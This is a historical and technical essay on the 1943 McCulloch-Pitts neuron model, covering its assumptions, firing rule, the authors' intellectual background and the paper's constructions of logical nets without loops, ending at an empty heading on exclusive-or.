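# The McCulloch-Pitts Neuron of 1943 and Its Place in the History of Neural Models

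## What the 1943 neuron is

The McCulloch-Pitts neuron is a simplified mathematical model of a nerve cell. It has two states, firing and silent, and it works in discrete time steps. At each step it fires if enough of its excitatory inputs were active at the previous step and none of its inhibitory inputs were. Its connections never change. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), published in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, sets out the model and a series of theorems about what networks of these cells can do.

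Warren McCulloch (1898–1969) was a psychiatrist and neuroanatomist who, according to the University of Illinois Archives, moved from Yale to the University of Illinois College of Medicine in 1941. Walter Pitts (1923–1969) was a logician at the University of Chicago and was about twenty when the paper came out.

Piccinini (2004) points out that an active community of biophysicists was already doing mathematics on neural networks in 1943, although writers on the subject often treat the paper as its start. He also points out that the paper was new in using logic and Alan Turing's notion of computation to explain what neural mechanisms might do. The neurons in the 1943 paper have no weights. Later accounts added these and other features, and many readers now meet the model as a unit with weights, some of them negative.

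A neuron has a cell body, the soma, and a long fibre, the axon, which carries signals away from it. The axon branches, and the junction between the end of a branch and another cell is a synapse. Activity at an excitatory synapse makes the receiving cell more likely to fire, while activity at an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. According to *Introducing the Neuron*, the opening section of the *Handbook of Brain Theory and Neural Networks*, one arriving signal generally has too small an effect to fire the cell, but many together may carry it past a threshold. The cell then sends an impulse down its axon. This impulse is all-or-none, meaning that it either travels at full strength or does not start, and stronger input does not make it larger. McCulloch and Pitts could apply logic to nerve cells because a cell that either fires or stays silent resembles a statement that is either true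 or false.

### The five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts listed five "physical assumptions" before proving anything. In plain words, with what each one leaves out, they are as follows.

1. A neuron fires completely or not at all. The logician Stephen Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, judged this close to the biological reality, and for the impulse itself it is. The assumption ignores the voltage across the cell's membrane, which rises and falls by degrees between impulses. In very short cells, such as the rods and cones of the eye, a graded change of voltage can carry the signal from one end to the other with no impulse at all.

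2. To fire, a neuron needs a fixed number of excitatory synapses active almost together, and neither their position on the cell nor the cell's recent history alters that number. "Almost together" meant within less than a quarter of a millisecond. This is a considerable simplification, and McCulloch and Pitts knew it. Their own introduction describes how a neuron that has just fired cannot fire again for a moment, then recovers, sometimes overshoots its normal excitability and sinks below it. As for position, *Introducing the Neuron* includes an example by Wilfrid Rall of a cell with four synapses at different distances from the place where impulses start. If the farthest synapse is active first and the nearest last, the four effects arrive together and the cell fires, whereas simultaneous activity may leave it silent. Rall's cell can therefore detect the direction of a moving spot of light.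 A single McCulloch-Pitts neuron cannot, because it only counts.

3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse, which the paper put at more than half a millisecond. Impulses travel at less than one metre per second in thin axons and at more than 150 in thick ones. Thin axons are usually short, though, and thick ones usually long, so McCulloch and Pitts argued that travel time makes little difference to when impulses from the same source arrive.

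4. One active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that moment, however strong the excitation. This is absolute inhibition. Physiologists had recently found inhibition that took less than a millisecond, too fast for a detour through an intermediate cell, so some synapses had to inhibit the receiving neuron directly. Experiment had not yet shown whether such a synapse blocked the neuron outright or merely made it harder to fire. McCulloch and Pitts chose the outright block and undertook to prove that, timing aside, nets can do the same things either way.

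5. The structure of the network does not change with time. No synapse appears, disappears or grows stronger, so the assumption leaves out learning. The authors did not deny that learning happens. They described it as an enduring change that can survive sleep and coma, and they offered fixed networks as formal stand-ins for changing ones, adding that neither of them took this equivalence for "a factual explanation".

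The model makes at least two more idealisations that are not on the list. The first is that all neurons share a common clock. McCulloch and Pitts measure time in whole synaptic delays from a single starting point, which makes sense only if every delay is equally long and all the neurons act in step. Kleene states explicitly that the moments at which a neuron can fire are the same for every neuron in a network. (*Introducing the Neuron* has a time unit comparable to the refractory period, the pause a neuron needs after firing, instead of the synaptic delay, but this is a later interpretation.) The second is that neurons are perfectly reliable. A McCulloch-Pitts neuron fires whenever the rule requires it and at no other time, which Kleene called unrealistic for both living neurons and machine parts.

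### The firing rule

A net is a finite set of these neurons with fixed connections. Some of them, the input neurons (called "peripheral afferents" in 1943), receive no synapses, and conditions outside the net determine when they fire. All the other neurons follow a single rule.

Take a neuron on which *k* other neurons make excitatory synapses. Let nᵢ be the number of synapses that the *i*-th of them makes, which is a positive whole number, and let xᵢ be 1 if that neuron fired at the previous time step and 0 if it did not. Suppose also that *m* neurons make inhibitory synapses on the cell, and let yⱼ be 1 or 0 in the same way. Finally, let *h* be the threshold, the smallest number of active excitatory synapses that makes the cell fire. Then the output is

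**1 if n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + … + nₖxₖ ≥ h and y₁ = y₂ = … = yₘ = 0; otherwise 0.**

The notation is modern, but the first theorem of the 1943 paper has the same content in the symbols of logic. It identifies every group of excitatory neurons whose synapses together are enough to fire the cell. The cell fires if and only if, one time step earlier, all the members of at least one such group fired and no inhibitory neuron did. The theorem uses synapse counts only for excitatory neurons, because one inhibitory synapse has the same effect as ten.

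The formula used here follows Kleene, who requires "at least a certain number h" of active excitatory endings. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that excitation "must exceed" the threshold, and their first theorem likewise requires a sum greater than a number θ, though their second assumption, with its "certain fixed number of synapses", reads more like "at least". Synapses come in whole numbers, so exceeding a whole-number θ means reaching at least θ + 1, and h = θ + 1. It is easy to get a circuit wrong by confusing the two conventions. For example, a neuron with two excitatory inputs of one synapse each and a stated threshold of 1 fires for either input under Kleene's convention but needs both under the 1943 wording.

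The paper's diagrams show that a neuron is meant to fire only when at least two of its excitatory synapses are active. Where one neuron can fire another by itself, its axon ends in two synapses on the second cell, and where two neurons have to fire together, each makes only one. This agrees with a remark in the introduction that nobody knew of a case of a single synapse firing a neuron. It also agrees with the first theorem, which requires θ to be greater than 0. The smallest whole number allowed is therefore 1, which gives h = 2.

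A neuron in the style of those diagrams might have a threshold of h = 2 and receive two synapses from each of two excitatory neurons, so n₁ = n₂ = 2, and one synapse from an inhibitory neuron. There are eight possible inputs. The last column of the table uses a different rule, relative inhibition, under which an active inhibitory synapse raises the neuron's threshold, here from 2 to 3, instead of blocking the neuron.

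| x₁ | x₂ | y | Sum 2x₁ + 2x₂ | Fires under the 1943 rule? | Fires under relative inhibition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | no | yes |

Under the 1943 rule this neuron computes "x₁ or x₂, and not y". Changing the synapse counts changes the function, even if the threshold stays the same. With one synapse from each excitatory neuron, the possible sums are 0, 1 and 2, and the cell computes "x₁ and x₂, and not y". With two synapses from the first neuron and one from the second, the first can fire the cell alone, and the second has no effect on the result.

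The principle is the same with more inputs. Kleene draws a neuron with threshold 3 that receives one synapse from each of three excitatory neurons and two inhibitory ones. It fires for only one of the 32 possible input patterns, when all three excitatory neurons are active and both inhibitory ones are silent.

The two kinds of inhibition give different results only in the bottom row of the table. Both excitatory neurons are active there, and the four active synapses exceed the threshold of 3 under relative inhibition, but no amount of excitation overcomes absolute inhibition.

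### Weighted sums and other textbook versions

Many introductions describe the 1943 neuron as computing a weighted sum. In a 1996 tutorial for the magazine *Computer*, Jain, Mao and Mohiuddin give each input a weight, positive for an excitatory synapse and negative for an inhibitory one, and the neuron fires when the weighted sum is above the threshold. They are describing a linear threshold unit, the general form that later learning machines used widely.

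The excitatory half of this description has some basis in the paper. Synapse counts act as weights, since a neuron with three synapses on a cell contributes three times as much as a neuron with one. But these counts of physical contacts are positive whole numbers, and the fifth assumption makes them fixed. The paper contains no procedure for tuning real-valued weights; training came later, with other machines. The inhibitory half has no basis in the 1943 rule, because inhibition is a separate condition and never enters the sum.

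For any given McCulloch-Pitts neuron, a sufficiently large negative weight has the same effect as the veto. In the table above, a weight of −3 on y would reduce the total in the bottom row from 4 to 1, below the threshold. Rojas (1996), in the textbook *Neural Networks*, gives a general formula for the size of this weight, which is the greatest possible excitation minus the threshold, plus one. So a linear threshold unit can reproduce anything a single 1943 neuron does.

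Not every linear threshold unit can be replaced by a single McCulloch-Pitts neuron, as the last column of the table shows. A linear threshold unit produces that column by firing when 2x₁ + 2x₂ − y is at least 2. If y has an inhibitory synapse on a McCulloch-Pitts neuron, the neuron must be silent in the bottom row, where the column requires it to fire. If y has no inhibitory synapse, switching y on can never stop the neuron from firing, but the column requires it to fire for x₁ alone and be silent for x₁ together with y. A small negative weight that strong excitation can overcome therefore lets a single unit compute functions that a single McCulloch-Pitts neuron cannot. McCulloch and Pitts showed that several of their neurons together can make up for the lack of such a weight, though the result may take longer to arrive.

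The university course text *Building Logic from Neurons* thus goes too far in saying that a single McCulloch-Pitts neuron can compute every threshold function, meaning every function that a weighted sum and a cut-off can produce. That is true of a linear threshold unit. The claim is odd because the preceding chapter, *The McCulloch-Pitts Neuron (1943)*, lists absolute inhibition among the ways the model differs from real neurons.

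Other teaching texts keep the veto but omit the synapse counts. Rojas builds the networks from "unweighted edges" and adds the excitatory inputs as x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Herrmann writes, "There are no weights", on the web page *McCullogh-Pitts Neuron*. A University of Washington course page, *McCulloch–Pitts “neuron”*, gives all inputs the same fixed weight. That is correct for single synapses, which each count for one, but not for neurons, since one neuron may make several synapses on another.

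The simplification limits what a single unit can compute, as an example with three excitatory inputs shows. If the first neuron makes two synapses on a cell, the other two make one each, and h = 3, the cell fires only when the first input is active along with at least one of the others. A unit that gives every input the same weight cannot do this, because it responds the same way to any two active inputs, whether they are the first and second or the second and third.

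A few pages later, Rojas recovers the ability to weight inputs by running several parallel edges from one unit to the next. A unit that fires when 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.3x₃ is at least 0.7 behaves exactly like one that fires when 2x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₃ is at least 7, and repeated edges can supply the weights 2, 4 and 3. The textbook presents this as a way of imitating weighted networks with unweighted ones, whereas in the 1943 paper repeated connections are part of the basic firing law. The same arithmetic suggests that positive fractional weights add little, because multiplying the weights and threshold by a common denominator turns the weights into synapse counts.

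The permitted threshold has also changed. McCulloch and Pitts required θ to be positive, so their neuron fires only when something excites it. It can compute "x and not y" but not "not y" alone. Rojas allows a threshold of zero, and a unit with that threshold fires at every step unless an inhibitory input is active. With a single inhibitory input, such a unit is a NOT gate.

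## Letters, earlier papers and recollections: why the authors thought in circuits

McCulloch and Pitts gave almost no reason in print for treating nerve cells as parts of a logical circuit. In the introduction to the 1943 paper, they wrote only that "many years ago one of us" had come to regard a neuron's response as equivalent to a proposition about whatever stimulates it, and they set his reasons aside as "impertinent to this argument". He must have been McCulloch, since Pitts was too young.

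Evidence for his reasons has to come from other documents, which differ a good deal in value. McCulloch's letters and a talk from 1942 and 1943 date from the time of the work, as do the papers that he, Pitts and their colleagues published before the joint paper appeared in December 1943. For the 1920s and most of the 1930s, there is little evidence besides later recollections. McCulloch wrote several autobiographical pieces between about 1948 and the late 1960s. Jerome Lettvin, a medical student in the early 1940s and a close friend of both men, published most of his recollections in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when the paper had long been famous.

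### The psychon

McCulloch remembered starting from psychology. In 1923, he wrote, he gave up trying to construct a logic of verbs and looked instead for the smallest possible mental event, which he called a "psychon". Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, a study of the paper's intellectual background, quotes his 1961 description. A psychon either happens or does not, and it happens only if its proper cause has happened, so its occurrence implies that the cause came before. It "proposes" this to later psychons, and psychons combine into the equivalents of more complicated propositions. Suppose one psychon happens only after a flash and another only after a bang. A third that happens only when the first has occurred without the second is then equivalent to the statement "there was a flash and no bang".

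McCulloch modeled the psychon partly on the gene. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, a memoir from the late 1960s, he recalled that the geneticist T. H. Morgan talked to him in 1923 about the puzzle of how a gene could be both a piece of matter on a chromosome and something that fixes the traits of a whole population. McCulloch wrote that this gave him the idea of a smallest message, and the idea that sensory information could flow through ranks of neurons as hereditary information flows through generations. His wording calls for caution because Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, dates the habit of describing life and mind as information to the 1940s. McCulloch was therefore describing 1923 in language from two decades later, though the idea itself may be as old as he said.

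A passage on Descartes in the same memoir helps explain how a nerve impulse could be a proposition. Descartes thought of nerves as bundles of fluid-filled tubes, and McCulloch suggested that a pulse in one tube would be true if the proper stimulus caused it and false if it arose in the wrong place. On this view, an impulse from a cold receptor amounts to the statement that something cold has touched the skin. If a blow to the nerve sets off the same impulse, the statement is false.

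McCulloch said he took the step from psychology to physiology in 1929. Like psychons, nerve impulses are all-or-none, and each depends on particular earlier events. He therefore identified psychons with impulses and treated excitation and inhibition between neurons as logical operations. Piccinini, who used McCulloch's archive in Philadelphia, reports that the early psychon theory is known only from passages in his later autobiographical essays. McCulloch's dates also conflict. A biographical sketch from about 1948 puts the logic of verbs at the end of the 1920s, but according to his later essays, he had abandoned it by 1923.

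Some earlier support comes from "The Logical Structure of Mind", a 1930 thesis by the psychiatrist Eilhard von Domarus. According to Abraham, von Domarus acknowledged McCulloch's help with it, so McCulloch was probably discussing logic and the mind by then. Better evidence is a letter, quoted at length by Piccinini, that McCulloch wrote in about February 1943 to Ralph Lillie, a physiologist at the University of Chicago. McCulloch told Lillie that he had at first used the notation of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic, merely to keep track of activity in nets of neurons. He credited his persistence with a real logical formulation to discussions with the biologist Joseph Woodger and the logician Frederic Fitch, whom he knew from his years at Yale.

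The letter is still a recollection, but of much more recent events, and McCulloch wrote it before the paper came out. It differs from his 1961 account, in which a theory of mind comes first and the neurons follow. In the letter, the theory began as "a mere calculus for keeping track of observed realities", and McCulloch took seven years to notice that it had implications for knowledge. Piccinini treats the two versions as successive stages of one development, which is possible, but McCulloch may also have tidied the story as he got older.

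It is clearer what McCulloch was keeping track of. From 1934 to 1940 he worked at Yale with the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne. They put strychnine on a small patch of an animal's cerebral cortex, which produced large electrical spikes there, and recorded where else spikes appeared. If strychnine at A gave spikes at B, they concluded that neurons ran from A to B. Strychnine at B sometimes produced no spikes at A, so the connections had a direction. These experiments, which the pair published from 1936 on, required no logic, but they produced something close to wiring diagrams. In *Introduction to Volume I* of McCulloch's collected works, Lettvin thought the one-way connections mattered to McCulloch because a logical system cannot have connections that carry information both ways.

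### Events that were their own ancestors

By his own account, McCulloch became interested in loops of neurons through patients he saw while working at Bellevue Hospital in New York between 1927 and 1929. Many had the hand tremor of Parkinsonism that followed encephalitis. A signal from the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, the contraction sends a signal back, and the cord responds with another. If this cycle kept repeating, the hand would shake. The tremor ran at roughly three to five beats per second, but too little was known about delays in the spinal cord to tell whether such a loop would produce that rate. McCulloch and a fellow intern, Samuel Wortis, debated whether this loop caused the tremor or whether something in the central nervous system was cycling at that speed and driving the muscle.

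They also suspected that epilepsy involved a vicious circle inside the brain. They wondered whether curare, which paralyses the muscles, would stop the brain's seizure activity as well as the thrashing. That is a reasonable test in principle, since paralysis would break a loop that ran through the muscles but not one inside the brain. McCulloch doubted that anyone then considered such loops a normal feature of the brain.

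Loops were also a problem for his notation. Piccinini, drawing on the later autobiographical writings, explains that McCulloch gave each neural event a time index and tried to trace every event to its causes, but thought that in a closed loop an event could be its own ancestor. If neurons A and B excite each other, A fires because B fired, and B fired because A fired, so A's firing appears among its own causes.

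Giving each firing a time step removes the contradiction, because A's firing at step 3, which helps cause its firing at step 5, is a separate event. A second difficulty remains. If A(t) means "A fires at step t", then A(t) is true exactly when B(t − 1) is, and B(t − 1) is true exactly when A(t − 2) is. Substituting again leads to A(t − 4), A(t − 6) and so on. In a net without loops, substitution stops after a fixed number of steps, when it reaches the input neurons. Here it never stops, and the formula doesn't show how the activity began. The 1943 paper deals with this by using statements about unspecified earlier times, and McCulloch later said that Pitts had worked out most of that part.

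In the 1943 paper, after mentioning McCulloch's early attempt, McCulloch and Pitts wrote that "two difficulties appeared", which were temporary changes in a neuron's responsiveness and learning. They introduced loops in the next paragraph, as a fact of anatomy that makes reference to the past indefinite. Only later accounts present loops as the great obstacle, although McCulloch and Pitts devoted enough effort to them in the paper to make this easy to believe.

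Other people had also written about loops by 1943. In July 1930 Lawrence Kubie published a paper in *Brain* on waves of excitation that travel in closed circuits. Piccinini calls it the first theoretical paper to postulate closed loops in the central nervous system, which Kubie used to explain memory. It came out after the conversations at Bellevue, and McCulloch regretted that he had not come across it at the time. According to Kay, he still did not know of it when he and Pitts began working together.

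According to Kay, Rafael Lorente de Nó's papers of 1932 and 1933 showed that loops matter in the vestibular system, which serves balance. McCulloch thought that loops might explain much more, including the pain that some amputees feel in a missing limb even after surgeons have cut the pathway that carries pain to the brain. He hoped they might also explain compulsive behaviour, anxiety, the early stages of conditioning and the lasting effects of shock therapy. Kay takes this list from a manuscript of the 1960s, so it may include ideas from after 1943. McCulloch had first thought of loops as a kind of disease, but by 1943 they were accepted enough that he and Pitts could write, without arguing the point, that the nervous system "contains many circular paths".

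### Neural networks in Chicago before 1943

When McCulloch moved to Chicago in 1941, a group there was already studying networks of neurons mathematically. Its founder, Nicolas Rashevsky, was a physicist from Ukraine who had come to biology through the physics of dividing droplets. He wanted a mathematical biology modelled on mathematical physics, and he defended unrealistic models by arguing that physicists also begin with things that do not exist, such as material points and ideal fluids. In 1939 he arranged for the creation of the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, the journal that later published McCulloch and Pitts.

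Rashevsky also accepted the all-or-none law, but like most physiologists of the time he worked with the frequency of impulses, which varies continuously. A stronger stimulus cannot enlarge the impulses in a fibre, but it can make them more frequent. He described excitation and inhibition by two quantities, e and i, and used differential equations to calculate how they change. In his 1938 book he used this theory to propose mechanisms for conditioned reflexes, for judgements such as "larger than", and even for "rational learning and thinking".

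Alston Householder, a member of the group, asked in 1941 what a whole network does under constant stimulation. He assumed that each fibre settles at a level of activity that depends linearly on its stimulus, and he looked for general propositions for deriving a network's behaviour from the properties of its fibres and their connections. His networks included loops, which caused him no logical trouble because a loop only puts the unknown on both sides of an equation. For example, ignoring thresholds, suppose a fibre with activity y receives a constant stimulus of 3 together with its own output multiplied by −½, so that it mildly inhibits itself. A steady state must satisfy y = 3 − ½y, so y = 2.

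Pitts had run away from home at about fifteen and attended classes at the University of Chicago without enrolling, studying logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and biophysics with Rashevsky. In three papers of 1942 and 1943 he simplified Householder's theory and extended it to networks that have not yet settled. He assumed that a signal takes the same time to travel along any fibre in a circuit and cross the synapse, and he used this time as his unit of time.

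He could then separate the "static problem" of finding the steady states from the "dynamic problem" of finding out whether they are stable. In the toy loop, the activity at each step is 3 minus half the activity at the step before. Starting from 0, it goes 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, and approaches 2. If the fibre inhibits itself four times as strongly, the rule becomes 3 minus twice the previous activity. There is still a steady state, at y = 1, but it is unstable. Starting from 1.1, the activity goes 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6, moving further from 1 at each step.

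In the third paper Pitts also formulated what he called the "inverse network problem", which is to construct a network that produces a given pattern of activity over time, if one exists. He solved a special case.

The joint paper of December 1943 has a good deal in common with this work.

| | Rashevsky, Householder and Pitts | McCulloch and Pitts |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of a neuron | A frequency of impulses, varying continuously | One impulse or none at each time step |
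| Mathematics | Differential and linear equations | Logic |
| Delay | In Pitts's papers, travel time plus synaptic delay, equal for all fibres of a circuit | Synaptic delay alone, equal for all neurons |
| From network to behaviour | Householder's general propositions | The first of the paper's two central problems |
| From behaviour to network | Pitts's inverse network problem | The second of the two problems |

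The authors also adopted Rashevsky's method of deliberate idealisation. In the same year they published a short follow-up, "A Statistical Consequence of the Logical Calculus of Nervous Nets", with Herbert Landahl, another member of the group. According to Piccinini, the three men tried to define Rashevsky's e and i in terms of the new theory. Abraham notes that in 1945 Rashevsky judged their theory to rest more directly on experiment than some of his own.

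The older work did not use logic. Piccinini finds no member of the group, including Pitts, who described networks of neurons in logical or computational terms before McCulloch arrived. Along with the mathematics, the subject of the theory changed from frequencies, such as 40 impulses per second, which are neither true nor false, to statements such as "this neuron fired at this step," which are one or the other.

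Rashevsky had proposed neural mechanisms for mental processes five years before the 1943 paper, so the paper was not the first neural network theory, or the first attempt to explain thought by networks of neurons. Lettvin nevertheless called it the first and so far the only theory for "generating a mental-like process from a nervous-like mechanism" in *Warren and Walter*, his memoir of McCulloch and Pitts. He mentions in the same memoir that he sometimes went to Rashevsky's seminars.

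Narrower claims are easier to defend. Piccinini calls the paper the first modern computational theory of mind and brain, where "modern" means that it uses Turing's mathematical notion of computation. That definition excludes Kenneth Craik, whose book of the same year appealed to computation only informally. Olshausen and Hillar similarly conclude in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI* that others had speculated about thought as computation, but nobody had tried to build such a theory out of neurons. The logic of circuits already existed, since Claude Shannon had applied it to electrical switches in 1938. McCulloch and Pitts applied it to nerve cells and, according to Abraham, worked independently of Shannon.

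### A theory of knowledge

In June 1942 McCulloch wrote to Frank Fremont-Smith, the medical director of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, that the impulses leaving a part of the nervous system are related to those entering it as logical consequences are to their antecedents. He concluded that neural behaviour is "essentially propositional". He also thought it was abstract, because a neuron can respond to part of the energy reaching the sense organs and ignore the rest.

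In the letter to Lillie, McCulloch set out to show how one might "see mechanistically the problem of ideas". He wrote that impulses correspond one to one with psychons, which refer to things as propositions do. A scientific theory would then be a natural product of the neurons of the scientist who holds it. He admitted leaving out all malfunction of the nervous system. As a psychiatrist he was perhaps more interested in malfunction than in regular activity, but it led to "a theory of error", and he wanted a theory of knowledge.

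McCulloch told the Illinois Psychiatric Society much the same in May 1943. Medicine had split into psychoanalysts and people who studied organs, who found it hard to talk to each other, and he traced this to the old division between mind and body. He saw two ways forward. One was the explanation of purposive behaviour by feedback that Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had just published. The other was an account of ideas and reasoning that he said would follow "in the next year or two", evidently meaning his work with Pitts. He also quoted the physiologist Charles Sherrington's complaint that mind "goes more ghostly than a ghost". McCulloch and Pitts declared the phrase out of date on the last pages of their paper.

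Neural detail was secondary to this. McCulloch and Pitts wrote in the 1943 paper that they would make whatever physical assumptions were "most convenient for the calculus". In the introduction to a later paper, *The Statistical Organization of Nervous Activity*, they told readers not to expect a review of neurophysiology, since their subject was "ideas and purposes". Pitts signed that paper too, so he shared the aim at least by then.

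The theory may not have been able to achieve this aim. McCulloch argued that because neural events stand in the same relations as propositions, they are propositional and therefore mental. Piccinini expects most readers to find this argument fallacious, and it does seem to be. Shannon's switches also stand in the relations of propositional logic, so if those relations were enough to have ideas, a telephone exchange would have ideas. Something else has to explain why an impulse is *about* its cause. Piccinini notes that McCulloch neither stated this problem explicitly nor solved it.

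### Who contributed what

McCulloch and Pitts met in the winter of 1941–42, in connection with Rashevsky's seminar. McCulloch recalled presenting his ideas there and meeting Pitts, while Lettvin recalled introducing them. Pitts and Lettvin soon moved in with the McCulloch family, and McCulloch and Pitts worked on the paper for about two years.

McCulloch gave Pitts generous credit, recalling that they worked mostly on loops and that Pitts solved the problem with mathematics McCulloch did not understand. The formal language came from Carnap, Pitts's teacher. Consistent with McCulloch's account, Aizawa (2012) concludes in *Warren McCulloch's Turn to Cybernetics* that Pitts brought clarity and rigour to views on psychons and circular causality that McCulloch already held.

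Lettvin gave Pitts more credit. In his *Introduction to Volume I* he wrote that the idea of embedding logic in neurons came only after the collaboration began, because Pitts was committed to logic as the key to nature in a way that McCulloch was not. He also said in an interview that Pitts had thought of the brain as a logical machine before he knew McCulloch. But in *Warren and Walter* he admitted that he did not know who had contributed what, and that he had not understood the paper when he helped draw its figures.

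The first of these claims conflicts with the letter to Lillie and with the 1943 paper, in which both authors say that one of them used logic for nets of neurons "many years ago". Those documents are better evidence than a memory from the 1980s. Lettvin's details also varied between tellings. In one version of a famous story, the twelve-year-old Pitts reads *Principia Mathematica* in a public library for three days, and in another for a week.

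The claim about what Pitts thought before he met McCulloch is harder to test. Piccinini points out that nothing in Pitts's own papers suggests a logical machine. But the papers appeared in 1942 and 1943, when Pitts was already working with McCulloch on the logic of neurons, and he left that work out of them. The omission is therefore little evidence of what he thought a year or two earlier. Because the papers appeared after the two men met, their dates also do not prove that he had the idea of a uniform delay before then, though Householder's influence on the papers makes it likely.

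McCulloch is also better documented than Pitts. His letters are in an archive, whereas Pitts, according to Kay, left no paper trail and destroyed much of his work in the late 1950s. On the available evidence, McCulloch had the idea of describing neurons with logic and Pitts did most of the mathematics. It is mostly impossible to tell which of them proposed a particular assumption or theorem.

### Lloyd's experiments and Turing's paper

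Between 1939 and 1941 the physiologist David Lloyd demonstrated that one neuron can excite or inhibit another with no cell in between. In a 1988 foreword that Piccinini quotes, Lettvin wrote that this finding "more than anything else" led McCulloch and Pitts to think of single neurons as performing logical operations. He made a similar claim in his introduction to the collected works, but he once told Kenneth Aizawa in conversation that Lloyd's work had "nothing" to do with the paper.

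Piccinini doubts that Lloyd inspired the theory, because McCulloch claimed to have held a logical view of the nervous system since about 1930. Piccinini also notes, following Aizawa, that the 1943 paper does not cite Lloyd. The missing citation proves little, because the paper, as Abraham observes, cites only mathematicians and logicians.

In a letter of June 1942, McCulloch listed what the logical description of neurons required. One item was inhibition, either directly at a synapse or indirectly, by keeping the necessary intermediate neurons busy. He thought the logic worked in both cases, so he did not need Lloyd's result to start developing it. Experiments like Lloyd's were instead the basis for the direct inhibitory synapses in the paper's fourth assumption. Lettvin may have remembered a real influence on the model but attached it to the wrong part.

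He was plainly mistaken about Alan Turing. In *Warren and Walter* he wrote that neither author knew Turing's 1936–37 paper on computability, and that Pitts first learned of it in 1944. But as Piccinini points out, McCulloch and Pitts mention both "a Turing machine" and Turing's definition of computability in their 1943 paper.

How much Turing mattered to them is less certain. At a symposium in 1948 McCulloch said that Turing's paper had led him in the "right direction", and Abraham treats Turing's machine as a central inspiration. Piccinini suggests that McCulloch and Pitts may even have borrowed the word "circle" from Turing, though they used it for a closed path of neurons, while Turing's "machines with circles" are machines that run on without producing the desired output. The 1943 paper explicitly discusses computation in a single paragraph near the end of the mathematical part. In the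 passages Piccinini quotes from McCulloch's letters and talk of 1942 and 1943, McCulloch refers repeatedly to logic and propositions but never to Turing or his machines. The two men may have had Turing in mind from the beginning, or they may have noticed the connection when most of the work was done.

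## Proofs about nets without loops: from a logical formula to a wiring diagram

The two central problems of the 1943 paper are to calculate what a given net will do and to find a net that behaves in a specified way, when such a net exists. McCulloch and Pitts solved both for nets without loops in a few pages.

In a net without loops, a signal never returns to a neuron it has already passed through. A neuron's current activity therefore depends only on a limited stretch of the past, which keeps the mathematics simple.

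### From a net to a formula

Let N₃(t) be the statement that neuron 3 fires at time step t. The firing rule provides a formula for every neuron except the input neurons, in terms of what happened one step earlier. Suppose that neurons 1, 2 and 3 are inputs, that neuron 4 fires when 1 and 2 are both active, and that neuron 5 fires when 4 is active and 3 is silent:

N₄(t) if and only if N₁(t − 1) and N₂(t − 1)

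N₅(t) if and only if N₄(t − 1) and not N₃(t − 1)

The second formula still mentions neuron 4, which is not an input. But the first formula holds at every time step, so N₄(t − 1) can give way to "N₁(t − 2) and N₂(t − 2)":

N₅(t) if and only if N₁(t − 2) and N₂(t − 2) and not N₃(t − 1)

This describes neuron 5 entirely in terms of outside input. The time steps differ because signals from neurons 1 and 2 cross two synapses to reach neuron 5, while signals from neuron 3 cross only one.

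Theorem I states that this always works in a net without loops, where every chain of substitutions ends at the input neurons.

The resulting formulas have a restricted form, which McCulloch and Pitts called a "temporal propositional expression". It starts from statements that particular neurons fire and allows four operations: moving a statement back by one time step, and joining two statements with "or", "and" or "and not". It does not allow "not" by itself.

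Frederic Fitch, a logician McCulloch knew from Yale, reviewed the paper and remarked that its system was not quite a logical calculus in the logicians' sense. As Piccinini explains, a calculus needs rules for deducing one expression from another, and the paper has only rules for forming expressions. The paper uses ordinary proofs to show which expressions match which nets.

### Four building blocks

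The second problem is the reverse of the first: constructing a net from a given formula. McCulloch and Pitts drew one small net for each of the four operations. The drawings all use a threshold of h = 2, so the nets differ only in their synapses. Later authors usually draw one synapse per connection and vary the threshold instead, with the same results.

| Block | The last neuron fires at step t if and only if | Synapses when h = 2 | Threshold with single synapses |
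|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | N₁(t − 1) | two from neuron 1 | 1 |
| Or | N₁(t − 1) or N₂(t − 1) | two from each neuron | 1 |
| And | N₁(t − 1) and N₂(t − 1) | one from each neuron | 2 |
| And-not | N₁(t − 1) and not N₂(t − 1) | two excitatory from neuron 1, one inhibitory from neuron 2 | 1 |

According to Theorem II, every temporal propositional expression can be realized by a net without loops. The proof works by substitution. To build a net for "A or B", where A and B are complicated expressions, one builds a net for each and uses their last neurons as the two inputs of an "or" block. If A and B consist of smaller expressions, one treats those in the same way until only single input neurons remain.

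If the net for A takes three steps and the net for B takes two, an "or" block attached to both would combine an answer about one moment with an answer about the next. Delay neurons correct this mismatch. Delaying "A or B" by a step has the same effect as delaying A and B by a step each, so a designer can put the delays wherever is convenient.

The 1943 proof adds more delay than necessary. It delays A by B's two steps and B by A's three, so both answers take five steps and the "or" block produces its result after six. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, delayed only the faster net and only by the difference, which reduces the total to four.

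Some delay always remains, so the theorem requires only that the net fire a fixed number of steps after the formula is true. Von Neumann pointed out that this delay is an important difference between a logical formula and any machine that represents it, since "time never occurs in logic". Adding delay neurons at the end makes the delay longer, so if one net computes a formula in four steps, other nets can compute it in five, six or any larger number.

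Engineers now call such blocks logic gates, and von Neumann took up the method in describing the design of digital computers.

### Building exclusive-or

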